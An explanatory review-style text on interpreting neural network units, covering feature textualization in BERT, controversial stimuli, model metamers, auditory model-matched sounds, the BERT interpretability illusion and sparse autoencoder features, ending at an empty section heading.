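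In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the result be a word. Their method, feature textualization, optimizes the list of numbers that BERT would normally receive for a word, then looks for the closest real words.

Across 924 neurons, the optimized input produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most effective word in BERT's vocabulary. The optimized inputs weren't close to any word, with an average similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word wasn't the one that activated the neuron most.

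Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, and that a label based on words is unfaithful because words reach only 3% of a neuron's potential activation. The first claim may well be right, but the 3% is weak evidence for it. BERT never receives the optimized inputs when it reads text, so the other 97% of the range doesn't affect how it processes language. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs may be adversarial, exploiting quirks of the network. They also tested one word at a time, which would miss a neuron that responds to a phrase.

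The method worked better for large groups of neurons. Baeumel and colleagues took the 250 neurons that responded most strongly to a word, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimized one input to excite them all. The word nearest to the resulting input was the original word in 67% of cases, but never when they used groups of ten. The test is partly circular, as they admit, because they chose the neurons by their response to the word, but it shows that the search can recover a word when enough neurons constrain it.

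Researchers who study language models have since mostly described units, including sparse autoencoder features, from passages of real text.

### How much a peak determines

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could predict about a unit from its most and least exciting inputs and its response to each. Suppose two units receive two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

$$r_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad r_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

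Two units may each compute a simple weighted sum of two pixels with values from 0 to 1. Both units respond most, with 1, when both pixels are at 1, and least, with 0, when both are at 0. But when the first pixel is at 1 and the second is at 0, one unit responds with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The two extremes don't distinguish even these simple units. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's response from its extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest responses.

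The example depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the researcher instead fixes the overall contrast, as in the mouse experiment, the best image for a weighted sum is the filter itself, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ have different peaks. But fixing the contrast doesn't solve the problem for the more complicated units that the method was meant for.

Further searches can reveal some of what the single most exciting image doesn't show about a neuron's tuning. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* synthesizes images for several chosen firing rates in V1 instead of only the highest. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* looks for varied images that all excite the same neuron. In the original mouse experiment, searches from different random starting points had converged on much the same image, which the researchers took as a sign that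 these neurons had few obvious invariances, but the later work found invariances in mouse V1. A search for only the strongest response can miss very different images that excite the neuron almost as much.

Unrelated photographs can also lie on such a ridge. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A single synthetic image might show a part that all three share, or only one of several patterns that excite the neuron. To find out which, an experimenter could remove that part from each photograph and see whether the response falls.

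## Testing brain-predicting networks with stimuli they were not fitted to

Natural images may not reveal which of several brain-predicting networks to trust. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine object-recognition networks, with 8 to 201 layers, with brain scans of 24 people. The participants looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, and the researchers measured how much activity patterns in inferior temporal cortex differed between the pictures in each of the 1,891 possible pairs. They then checked whether each network treated the same pairs as similar or different.

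After training on photographs but before any fitting to brain data, the nine networks captured about a fifth of the explainable variance on average, and some did clearly better than others. Storrs and colleagues then used brain data to reweight each network's features and layers, and tested the reweighted networks on other people and other pictures. The average rose to 48%, and the networks differed from each other no more than the participants did.

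The pictures were cut-outs on a grey background, and each test used only 12 of them, so a larger set might have separated the networks. But more photographs don't help if two features nearly always occur together. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network could label new photographs as accurately as one that uses the animal's appearance. An experimenter needs a picture that the two networks label differently to tell them apart.

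### Images on which two models disagree

A controversial stimulus is an input that two models classify differently. Suppose that model A should see a 7 in an image and model B should see a 3. Golan and colleagues score the image $x$ by

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to model A. Each model rates every digit separately, so its probabilities needn't add up to 1. The minimum makes the score only as high as its weakest part. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, while B gives 0.85 for a 3 and 0.30 for a 7, the four parts are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and the score is 0.70. The researchers wanted at least 0.75, so B would have to become surer that there is no 7.

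A computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise this score, much as it does when searching for a neuron's most exciting input. This search doesn't require the right answer in advance. A person who looks at the resulting image can't agree with both models, so at least one model must be wrong about what people see.

Golan and colleagues first applied the method to nine models that classify handwritten digits. Most were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map an image to a label. Others were generative and had also learned what images of each digit look like. The best known generative model, analysis by synthesis, has a separate network for each digit and picks the digit whose network could most plausibly have produced the image. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones.

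When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative networks, the image usually looked like meaningless texture, though one network confidently detected a 3 in it and the other a 7. When a discriminative network was paired with a generative model, people nearly always saw the digit that the generative model had detected. The analysis-by-synthesis model predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by a much simpler generative model that compares an image's pixels with those of the training examples.

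The researchers repeated the experiment with seven models that classify small colour photographs, and again a model with a generative part came first:

| | Digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial images | 720 | 420 in each of two batches |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| Observers | 30 | 60 |
| Best on all images together | Analysis by synthesis | A hybrid, partly generative network |
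| Best on ordinary images alone | Discriminative networks | A discriminative network |

The last two rows disagree, which weakens the claim that people recognise objects generatively. About 88% of the images in each experiment were controversial, so the overall ranking mostly reflects those. With mostly ordinary images, a discriminative network might have ranked first. The simple pixel model also ranked second on digits but last on photographs. Golan and colleagues point out that the true model should rank first on both kinds of image, and no model did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

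### Sentences that separate language models

The same approach works for text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. The models ranged from a table of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2, a network OpenAI released in 2019.

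The nine models predicted people's choices about equally well when the sentences were drawn at random from Reddit comments, and even the table of word pairs did quite well. The researchers then searched the comments for pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders. People had written these sentences too, but GPT-2 and a similar network, RoBERTa, now predicted the choices best, and the word-pair table predicted them worst.

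Replacing words one at a time to increase the models' disagreement separated them further. GPT-2 again did well overall, but it gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

Some of the weaker models scored well below 50%. This can happen because if two models always disagree, each human choice agrees with exactly one of them, so their scores add up to 100%. A model that gets 70% against one model might get 40% against a better one. The scores are therefore useful for ranking models but don't measure how often a model would be wrong about ordinary sentences.

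Golan and colleagues also compared each original sentence with versions that one of the models rated at least as probable. People preferred the original so consistently that every model, including GPT-2, scored below 50%. An earlier study had reported that GPT-2 could account for nearly all the explainable variance in brain responses to natural sentences. The two results are compatible because the earlier study fitted weights from GPT-2's internal activity to the brain data, and this fitting could have picked out a useful part of that activity even if the model's sentence probabilities were wrong. Features that predict the brain's response may also only be correlated with the ones that cause it.

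Both experiments with controversial stimuli tested models against people's judgements, not recordings of neurons. A failure therefore means that the whole model doesn't behave like a person, but one of its layers could still resemble a brain area.

### Inputs that a model can't tell apart

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but have the same effect on a system. For example, two lights made of different wavelengths can look the same colour because each of the eye's three types of cone responds equally to both. Models have metamers too. If one stage keeps only the average of two pixels, then pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 produce the same result as two pixels of 0.5, and no later stage can recover the difference.

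Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this to find out what networks ignore. They took a photograph $\mathbf{x}_0$ and recorded the activations $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}_0)$ at one stage of a network. Then they started with noise and changed it to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}_0)\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}_0)\rVert}$$

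An image counted as a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original photograph and its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of two random photographs match each other. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They should recognise the metamers if the network discards only information that people also discard.

People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which still looked much like the photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard networks tested. The result was similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words. People often heard only noise in metamers from the late stages, even though the network still identified the word.

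Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so training on labelled images wasn't the cause. Training networks on images that forced them to use shape made no difference, so their tendency to rely on texture wasn't the cause either. The problem was smaller after adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to make the network fail. But people still recognised the late metamers less well than ordinary photographs.

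Feather and colleagues compared a network whose first stage consisted of filters modelled on V1 with one that blurred images before shrinking them, which prevents false patterns. Both resisted adversarial changes equally well, but people recognised the second network's metamers much more often. This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to make networks more brainlike by copying the brain's anatomy.

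The metamers also revealed differences that did not show up in ordinary brain comparisons. The first five networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a widely used benchmark of how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system. Across 26 visual models, the benchmark score was not significantly related to how well people recognised the metamers.

Other networks also failed to recognise most of the late metamers, which suggests that the differences a network ignores are partly specific to that network. People might also ignore differences specific to them. If so, the mismatch would count less against the networks. Researchers can't compute a person's metamers as they can a network's, because they don't have access to all the activity in the brain, but *MAME* describes a way to search for them using people's judgements. Feather and colleagues reply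 that changes to training and design made the networks less idiosyncratic, so the problem isn't inevitable in a recognition system.

Passing the test would prove little, because a model that simply copied its input would also pass. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. Failing the test rules out the tested stage as a full account of recognition, but the brain may still use that stage's features alongside others.

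### Matched sounds in primary and non-primary auditory cortex

The clearest test of this kind on brain responses comes from research on hearing. Earlier studies had found that a standard model predicts brain scans fairly well throughout human auditory cortex. The model passes a sound through a simulated cochlea and then through a bank of spectrotemporal filters, each tuned to a certain speed and spacing of changes in the spectrogram. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, suspected that this success was partly due to correlations in natural sounds. For example, speech has a typical rhythm, so the filters could predict a region's response to speech even if the region actually responds to another feature of it, such as particular speech sounds.

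A brain scan measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and adds up activity over seconds. If the model is right, the response of voxel $i$ is therefore a weighted sum of the filters' time-averaged outputs:

$$v_i = \sum_k z_{ik}\,a_k \qquad\qquad a_k = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T g\big(m_k(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $m_k(t)$ is the output of filter $k$, $g$ is an unknown curve that turns it into a firing rate, $T$ is the length of the response and $z_{ik}$ is the weight of filter $k$ in that voxel. Researchers usually estimate the weights and use them to predict new responses. Norman-Haignere and McDermott instead adjusted a noise until each filter's output spent the same share of time at each value as it did for the natural sound. Every $a_k$ is then the same for both sounds, whatever $g$ is, so the model predicts the same response to both in every voxel, and the researchers didn't need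 to know the weights.

A filter's values could occur in a different order in the matched sounds, many of which were clearly unnatural. They had the overall rhythm and spectrum of speech or music but lacked recognisable speech sounds or melodies.

The researchers played 36 natural sounds and their matched versions to people in a scanner. They measured the difference as the mean squared error between the two sets of responses, divided by the error expected if the sounds had been paired at random. A score of 0 means identical responses and 1 means no correspondence. For example, if two natural sounds evoke responses of 1 and 3, and their matched versions evoke 0.5 and 1.5, the responses are perfectly correlated, so correlation would not reveal the difference in size. The error is 1.25 and the error expected from random pairing is 2.25, which gives a score of 0.56.

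In primary auditory cortex, the scores were close to 0 after the researchers corrected for noise in the scans. The scores rose steadily with distance from primary auditory cortex and approached 1 in some voxels. The responses most specific to speech and to music had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, mainly because the matched sounds evoked weaker responses. Predicting the responses to natural sounds in the usual way gave fairly good results in both primary and non-primary regions, which hid most of the contrast between them.

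This is much better evidence about non-primary cortex than about primary cortex. A high score shows that some neurons in the voxel respond to something the model leaves out. But a voxel can score low and still contain such neurons, because its response averages over a huge number of cells. The low scores in primary cortex are therefore compatible with the poor predictions that spectrotemporal receptive fields made for single neurons in guinea pigs and rats. The results do rule out simpler accounts, because matching only the cochlea's output, only the changes over time, or only the changes across frequency left clear differences even in primary cortex.

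The later paper *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* (2021) gives example scores for ferrets of 0.08 in primary cortex and 0.13 outside it, compared with 0.08 and 0.67 for humans. A model can therefore pass this test in ferrets and still fail it in humans, at least outside primary cortex.

### From natural films to artificial patterns

A network trained on natural films should also predict how a neuron responds to gratings or dots. Turishcheva and colleagues tested this in the Sensorium 2023 competition, which used recordings from 78,853 V1 neurons in ten mice. Competitors trained networks on an hour of film per mouse. The main contest scored predictions for new film clips, and a second contest scored them for still photographs, randomly moving dots, flashing spots, drifting patches of grating, and noise that moved in one direction.

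The organisers supplied three networks for competitors to beat. The table gives the correlation between their predictions and the neurons' responses in the final test:

| Network | Films, single showings | Other stimuli, single showings | Films, averaged responses | Other stimuli, averaged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Convolutional network | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
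| Fourteen convolutional networks combined | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

All three networks did worse outside the type of stimuli they were trained on. For averaged responses, the convolutional networks kept about two thirds of their score and the recurrent one only about half. But the scores aren't corrected for noise. If the repeatable part made up 10% of the variance in single responses to films and 5% for dots, a perfect model's correlation with responses averaged over ten showings would be 0.73 for films and 0.59 for dots. The score would therefore drop even if the model generalised perfectly.

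The competition also wasn't a pure test of whether networks fitted to films transfer to other stimuli. The organisers had accidentally released the test responses for five of the mice, so they let competitors train on those recordings and scored the networks on the other five. A competitor could therefore have trained a network on the first five mice's responses to dots and gratings.

In 2025, a group that included some of the organisers published a larger "foundation model" of mouse visual cortex. They trained its shared part on films shown to several mice, then adapted it to a new mouse with a small amount of film. The adapted model predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it had not been trained on, including moving noise, and recovered the orientation, direction of motion and screen position that individual neurons preferred.

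*Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli* (2025) introduces ViV1T, another network trained only on films of natural scenes. It outperformed earlier models on both natural and artificial films, and reproduced the neurons' selectivity for orientation and direction and the way patterns outside the receptive field change a response. It also predicted a new effect. For some neurons, the surroundings lower the response at high contrast but raise it at low contrast. The researchers confirmed this in living mice.

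Correctly predicting the change from suppression to excitation is more convincing than recovering a preferred orientation, which many models of V1 can do, because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

Networks seem to transfer better from films to artificial patterns than the reverse. In 2018, researchers found that a network trained on films could also predict responses to noise well if they refitted only its last layer, but they could not adapt a network trained on noise to films this way.

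Yifei Ren and Pouya Bashivan (2023) compared many networks as models of neurons in the monkey visual system, including on synthetic images unlike those used for fitting. How well a network recognised objects in distorted or unfamiliar kinds of picture didn't indicate how well its predictions of neural responses generalised. Adversarially trained networks often generalised better, but the most robust ones weren't reliably the best. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern with metamers.

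### Whether synthesized stimuli are a fair test

People don't encounter controversial digits or late-stage metamers outside a laboratory. A defender of the networks could argue that vision evolved and developed to handle natural scenes, so a model should be judged on those, and failing on other stimuli doesn't make it wrong.

Golan and colleagues reply that a network with enough parameters can learn to label natural images correctly by the wrong method, so only images from outside its training can reveal the method. This is right if the model is supposed to describe a mechanism. The eye and brain respond to any pattern of light that reaches them, and a model of how they work should predict that response. People's responses to odd images aren't arbitrary either, since their responses to the controversial images matched each other's more closely than any model's responses matched theirs.

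The comparison may also be unfair because the people in the digit experiment had seen countless things that aren't digits, whereas most of the networks had seen only digits. A network might find a 3 in a meaningless texture only because it had never learned that an image could contain no digit. The researchers tested this by training one network on many images without digits, and it still found digits in unrecognisable images. That makes the explanation less likely, though no network's training set comes close to a person's experience.

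Feather and colleagues also had to decide whether to require their metamers to be smooth or natural-looking, as researchers who visualise networks often do. This requirement made the metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs. It also defeats the purpose of the test, because it supplies some of the structure that the network should have preserved on its own.

The Reddit experiment avoids much of the objection. Its controversial pairs were sentences that people had written, and they separated models that random sentences from the same source could not. The search made only the pairing of the sentences unusual. An experimenter could search a collection of photographs or sounds for controversial ones in the same way before synthesizing any. This would work only if the models disagreed on some of the collection, and the networks' errors on those items would still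 not show how often they fail on the rest.

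## The BERT experiment, in which one neuron seemed to mean something new in each dataset

A unit's maximally activating examples depend on the dataset, so its feature label may too. Researchers measured how much these labels can differ between datasets in Google's language model BERT.

BERT learned by filling in words missing from ordinary text. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers, which its twelve layers revise in turn. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) treated each position in the final layer's list as a neuron and looked for what made it active.

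The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions posted on Quora, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, ordinary Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 final-layer values at one token as the sentence's embedding. They collected the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a neuron most. Two annotators read each set of ten and looked for something the sentences shared, such as a topic, a word or a similar length.

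### Neuron 221

In the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meanings of songs. In the Wikipedia question-answering data, they opened with dates, and in the novels, they described characters handling objects. A researcher who had only the Quora data would have had a clear label for the neuron's feature and no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which a description of a unit looks clear on one dataset but doesn't hold on others. People wrote the text in all four datasets for their own purposes, so a description can fail on new inputs even without artificial stimuli.

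Neuron 221 wasn't an unusual case. The annotators also read sets of sentences that had nothing to do with a neuron, without knowing which sets these were:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number tested | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 neurons | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 directions | 82% |
| At random | 29 sets | 14% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The average would be 1 if each neuron had a single meaning that appeared in every corpus. Some patterns probably recurred in a second corpus, because at a rate of 80%, about 3.2 of a neuron's four sets would show a pattern.

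### Why the random directions matter

A random direction is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers, with weights chosen by chance. Annotators found patterns in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. They found patterns just as often in the sets for random directions, though there was no reason to expect any of those directions to stand for a concept. Finding a theme in a neuron's ten top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special part of the network.

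These results don't establish that neurons are no better than random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. If each neuron and each direction counts as one observation, the margin of error on the difference between 80% and 82% is about 20 percentage points. The true margin is probably smaller, because each neuron was tested on four corpora, but the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for neurons.

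### How the illusion arises

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the embedding space, sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A made-up space with two dimensions shows how the first two work together. Each corpus has two groups of similar sentences. The neuron is the first coordinate, $x$, and the random direction is $0.6x + 0.8y$:

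| Corpus | Group of sentences | x (the neuron) | y | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Song meanings | 5 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Quora | Careers | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Wikipedia | Opening with a date | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Wikipedia | Rivers | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Novels | Handling objects | −3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Novels | Farewells | −5 | 4 | 0.2 |

Depending on the corpus, the neuron is most active for song meanings, dates or handled objects, just like neuron 221. The random direction has its highest values for careers, rivers or farewells, which are equally coherent topics. Any direction has a highest value somewhere in each corpus, and any group of similar sentences found there will look like its meaning.

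The labels are also poor predictors of the neuron's behaviour on other datasets. Its label on Wikipedia would be "dates", but a question about careers activates it more than any sentence with a date does. Merging the corpora before the search wouldn't help much, because the top sentences would then all be about songs.

If the corpora overlapped completely, similar sentences would activate the neuron most strongly in each one, and the same label would fit them all. If nearby sentences had nothing in common, the top ten sentences would look like a random set.

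Annotators seeing patterns that aren't there can explain only a small part of the result. If they reported a pattern in 14% of the sets that have none, about 77% of the neurons' sets would still need to have a real pattern for the overall rate to reach 80%.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can be related to a direction:

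- **A global concept** becomes steadily more common, or steadily less common, along the direction in every corpus.
- **A dataset-level concept** does this in one corpus but not in the others.
- **A local concept** belongs to a cluster of neighbouring sentences. It can fill the top ten without having any steady relation to the direction across the rest of the corpus.

Suppose that Wikipedia has another group of sentences with dates at $x = -3$ in the made-up space. As the neuron's activation rises, the sentences would mention dates, then rivers, then dates again. "Dates" would be a local concept, even though the ten most activating sentences would look the same as before.

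To see how common each kind is, the researchers tracked how often individual words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. In any single corpus, the word's frequency only rose or only fell for between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four corpora.

Even 1.9% is more than chance would produce. If a pair's results in the four corpora were independent, pass rates between 22.7% and 29.6% would leave only 0.3% to 0.8% of pairs passing in all four. A few global relations therefore seem to exist, and word counts may miss others. For example, a neuron that responds to music might be associated with "lyrics" on Quora and "sang" in novels. A global pair could also easily fail in at least one corpus by chance. If each such pair had a 70% chance of passing in each corpus, only 24% would pass in all four.

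These figures help with a disagreement about the cause of the illusion. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, suggest that it comes from judging a label only on the inputs that activate a neuron most. They illustrate the flaw in this test with a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the dogs and the cat activate the neuron. The label "animal" fits all three, so it gets the same perfect score as "pet". The mistake appears only when someone also checks the other three pictures.

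Oikarinen and colleagues are right about part of the problem, because the same check on a whole corpus would expose local concepts. It wouldn't expose dataset-level concepts, which hold throughout that corpus. Far more word relations held in one corpus than in all four, so a second corpus is still needed even with better scoring on the original data.

### What the experiment leaves open

The annotators examined 25 of the 768 neurons in the final layer, and only at one token. The researchers looked briefly at layers 2 and 7 and saw similar results, but the full analysis covers one layer of one model. The experiment also tests only what activates a neuron, and Shi and colleagues say that whether BERT uses the neuron's value for anything is a separate question.

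Baeumel and colleagues, who synthesized inputs for BERT's neurons, take the result to show that none of the dataset concepts reflects what a neuron encodes. This claim is slightly stronger than the word counts support.

The word "neuron" also refers to two different things in a transformer, the type of network used in BERT and most later language models. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, whose units pass their input through a nonlinear function one at a time. The layer then adds its result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and the final-layer neurons in the BERT study are positions in that list. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that these positions should have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the network's output unchanged. This isn't possible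 for feed-forward units, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The BERT result may therefore be weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons than about the residual stream, where theory already predicted that a neuron would resemble a random direction.

### Later evidence from other language models

Shi and colleagues discuss the experiment in their survey but cite no direct replication. Later work has tested parts of it in other ways.

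The argument from rotation is only roughly true. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual dimensions behave differently from random directions in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in 12 language models without relying on annotators. For a property such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, they found the position in the residual stream that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation again on held-out examples. They repeated this after rotating the space at random, which keeps the distances between points but replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons.

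Across five sets of properties, from word endings to emotional ratings, the original neurons had slightly higher average correlations than the rotated ones, by 0.018 to 0.054. Neurons in one model also matched neurons in another a little better before rotation (0.27) than after it (0.25). The advantage was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training. But a rotation chosen to fit the properties did far better than the original neurons in every model.

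A neuron is therefore a slightly better place to look for a concept than a random direction, but usually a poor one compared with the best direction. This small advantage is compatible with the 80% and 82% in the BERT experiment. De Varda and colleagues didn't test whether a label from one corpus holds on another, so their result doesn't rule out the illusion. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find better directions.

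There is more reason to expect stable meanings in feed-forward neurons, but the evidence is mixed. Elhage and colleagues spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. In ordinary networks of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible theme for about 35% of the neurons. This is lower than BERT's 80% partly because they required one theme to explain at least 80% of the strongest activations. They didn't include random directions, and they later became more pessimistic about the method because it shows only what a neuron does when it is highly active.

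Other researchers choose neurons by their effect on the output. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) describes work on "knowledge neurons" in BERT's feed-forward layers, which contribute strongly when the model fills in a particular fact. The method keeps only neurons that matter for several prompts expressing the same fact, which is a small test of consistency. These may be some of the rare neurons with a global meaning, although short prompts about facts are a narrow kind of text.

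Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights favour one particular next word, such as "go". They argue that the illusion may not affect these neurons, because the prompts came from a collection that mixes code, books and academic writing. Each neuron's label, the word it favours, also comes from the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on a corpus. But the label describes only the neuron's effect on the prediction, not which contexts activate it. The researchers had GPT-4 describe the contexts in which earlier parts of GPT-2 Large activate these neurons, and its descriptions scored 0.575 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

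The closest evidence from recent models concerns "hallucination neurons", whose activity predicts that a model is about to give a false answer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on these neurons in five models and tested the classifiers on questions from other subjects. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 across subjects. For some pairs of subjects it was below 0.5, so neurons that predicted errors in one subject predicted correct answers in the other.

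*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. No hallucination neuron was common to all three datasets, but classifiers trained on one dataset still worked on others. This is possibly because many neurons carry overlapping information, so different ones are selected in each dataset. A combination of neurons could then keep its meaning across datasets even when a list of individual neurons does not.

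Some newer labelling methods are designed for neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) collects text that strongly activates each neuron, from both chatbot conversations and web pages, then counts the distinct concepts associated with that neuron. For neuron 221, such a method could list songs, dates and handled objects. The list would be more complete than any single label, but a fifth corpus could still add to it.

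## Sparse autoencoder features and automatic labels on new text

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so no short label fits it. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Concepts can share neurons with little confusion because few are present at once. A passage about tax law, for example, rarely mentions penguins. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) say that many researchers moved from labelling neurons to labelling the features of sparse autoencoders because single neurons respond to unrelated things.

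### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer of the model. A sparse autoencoder turns it into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$, then tries to rebuild the original:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation of one feature, and $f$ sets weak or negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that its feature contributes, and together these directions form the dictionary. A feature is therefore also a linear-nonlinear unit, with the model's internal activity as its stimulus.

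Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = E\big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\,\big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest activations. Because $E$ is an average over the training text, the dictionary depends on that text, just as the slope of the line fitted to $x^2$ depended on the stimuli.

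### The text that trains the dictionary

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to one token in 100 of chat transcripts, but only to one in 100,000 of web text. Omitting the concept from the dictionary adds about 0.01 to the average reconstruction error on chats and 0.00001 on web text. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so training on web text will probably use them for other concepts. Making chats 1% of the training text would only raise the concept's frequency to roughly one token in 10,000. A broad training corpus helps, but the proportions of its sources also matter.

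In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, and the reconstruction score did not indicate which ones were missing.

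Chat models have a direction that is important for refusing harmful requests. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues reported that an autoencoder trained on ordinary web text could not reconstruct this direction well from a few interpretable features, while one trained on chat transcripts did better. Changing the training text is a simple remedy, but a researcher has to know which concept matters before choosing the text.

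An autoencoder's output is a simplified copy of the model's activity, and such copies can fail on unfamiliar data. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified their internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar values. The simplified models matched the originals less well on new kinds of input, such as deeper nesting, than on familiar data. The study didn't test sparse autoencoders, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly concludes that their reconstruction objective doesn't guarantee how features behave outside the training distribution.

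### The text that supplies the label

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. Researchers now label autoencoder features in much the same way, and Neuronpedia, a public directory, publishes many of the results. Some users treat these labels cautiously. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for example, calls its labels "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names.

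The passages used to label a feature need not come from the text that trained the dictionary. Feldhus and Kopf's survey includes five studies that describe parts of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, using RedPajama, SlimPajama, The Pile, C4, and a mix of chats and web pages. The training text affects which features exist, but their labels depend on the passages used to describe them. For example, a feature for refusals might exist because the dictionary was trained on chats, but get the label "rejection letters" if its top passages come from web pages.

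### How the choice of examples changes a score

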